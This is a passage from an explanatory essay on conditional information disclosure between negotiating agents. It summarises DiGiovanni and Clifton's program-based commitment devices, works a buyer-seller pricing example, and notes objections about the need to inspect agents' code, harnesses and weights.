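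A buyer with a high limit has a similar reason to stay silent. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses this kind of relationship, in which the better-informed side would lose its gains if the other side knew everything. In some equilibria, being able to prove its private information leaves the informed side worse off than if it had no evidence to show, presumably because its silence then counts against it.

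Sometimes an agent can't reveal a useful fact without also revealing a harmful one. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country that could avoid a war by proving that its army is strong. Inspectors who confirmed this would also discover which of two places is its weak point, and the rival could then attack there. The strong country therefore refuses the inspection, and if the rival thinks the country is unlikely enough to be strong, the two go to war.

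Their solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device, such as a computer program, that examines the other's device before revealing anything. It discloses its side's private information only if the other device has committed to using that information in an agreed way. Otherwise, it withholds the information and punishes the other side. They prove that this can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could expect under the others' harshest punishment. These outcomes include all the efficient ones that meet this condition, where no player could do better without another doing worse.

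For the purchase, suppose the part costs the seller $60 and the buyer's limit is $80. At $90 there will probably be no deal. If the buyer reveals its limit unconditionally, the seller can ask for $80 and keep the whole gain. Under conditional disclosure, the buyer's program could check, before revealing the limit, that the seller's program will charge halfway between the cost and the limit if the limit is below $90, and $90 otherwise. The two would then agree on $70 and gain $10 each. A buyer with a limit of $200 would still pay $90, so disclosure wouldn't hurt it. The seller gives up only the chance to charge more than $90, which it couldn't have used without knowing the limit.

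The rule would also have to cover the rest of the context. If the buyer's program proves the limit by showing the full context, the seller may also read that the part must arrive by Friday and add a charge for fast delivery. The programs must also avoid waiting for each other forever. A program can do this by cooperating only with an exact match of the program it expects, but that excludes other programs that would behave just as well. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore construct programs that can cooperate without an exact match and still finish running.

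They describe these abilities as beyond the systems of 2023. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or their models' source code, which may be impractical, and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. If the buyer is a language-model agent, the seller would have to inspect its harness and system prompt as well as its weights, and the buyer would have to inspect whatever program sets the seller's price.
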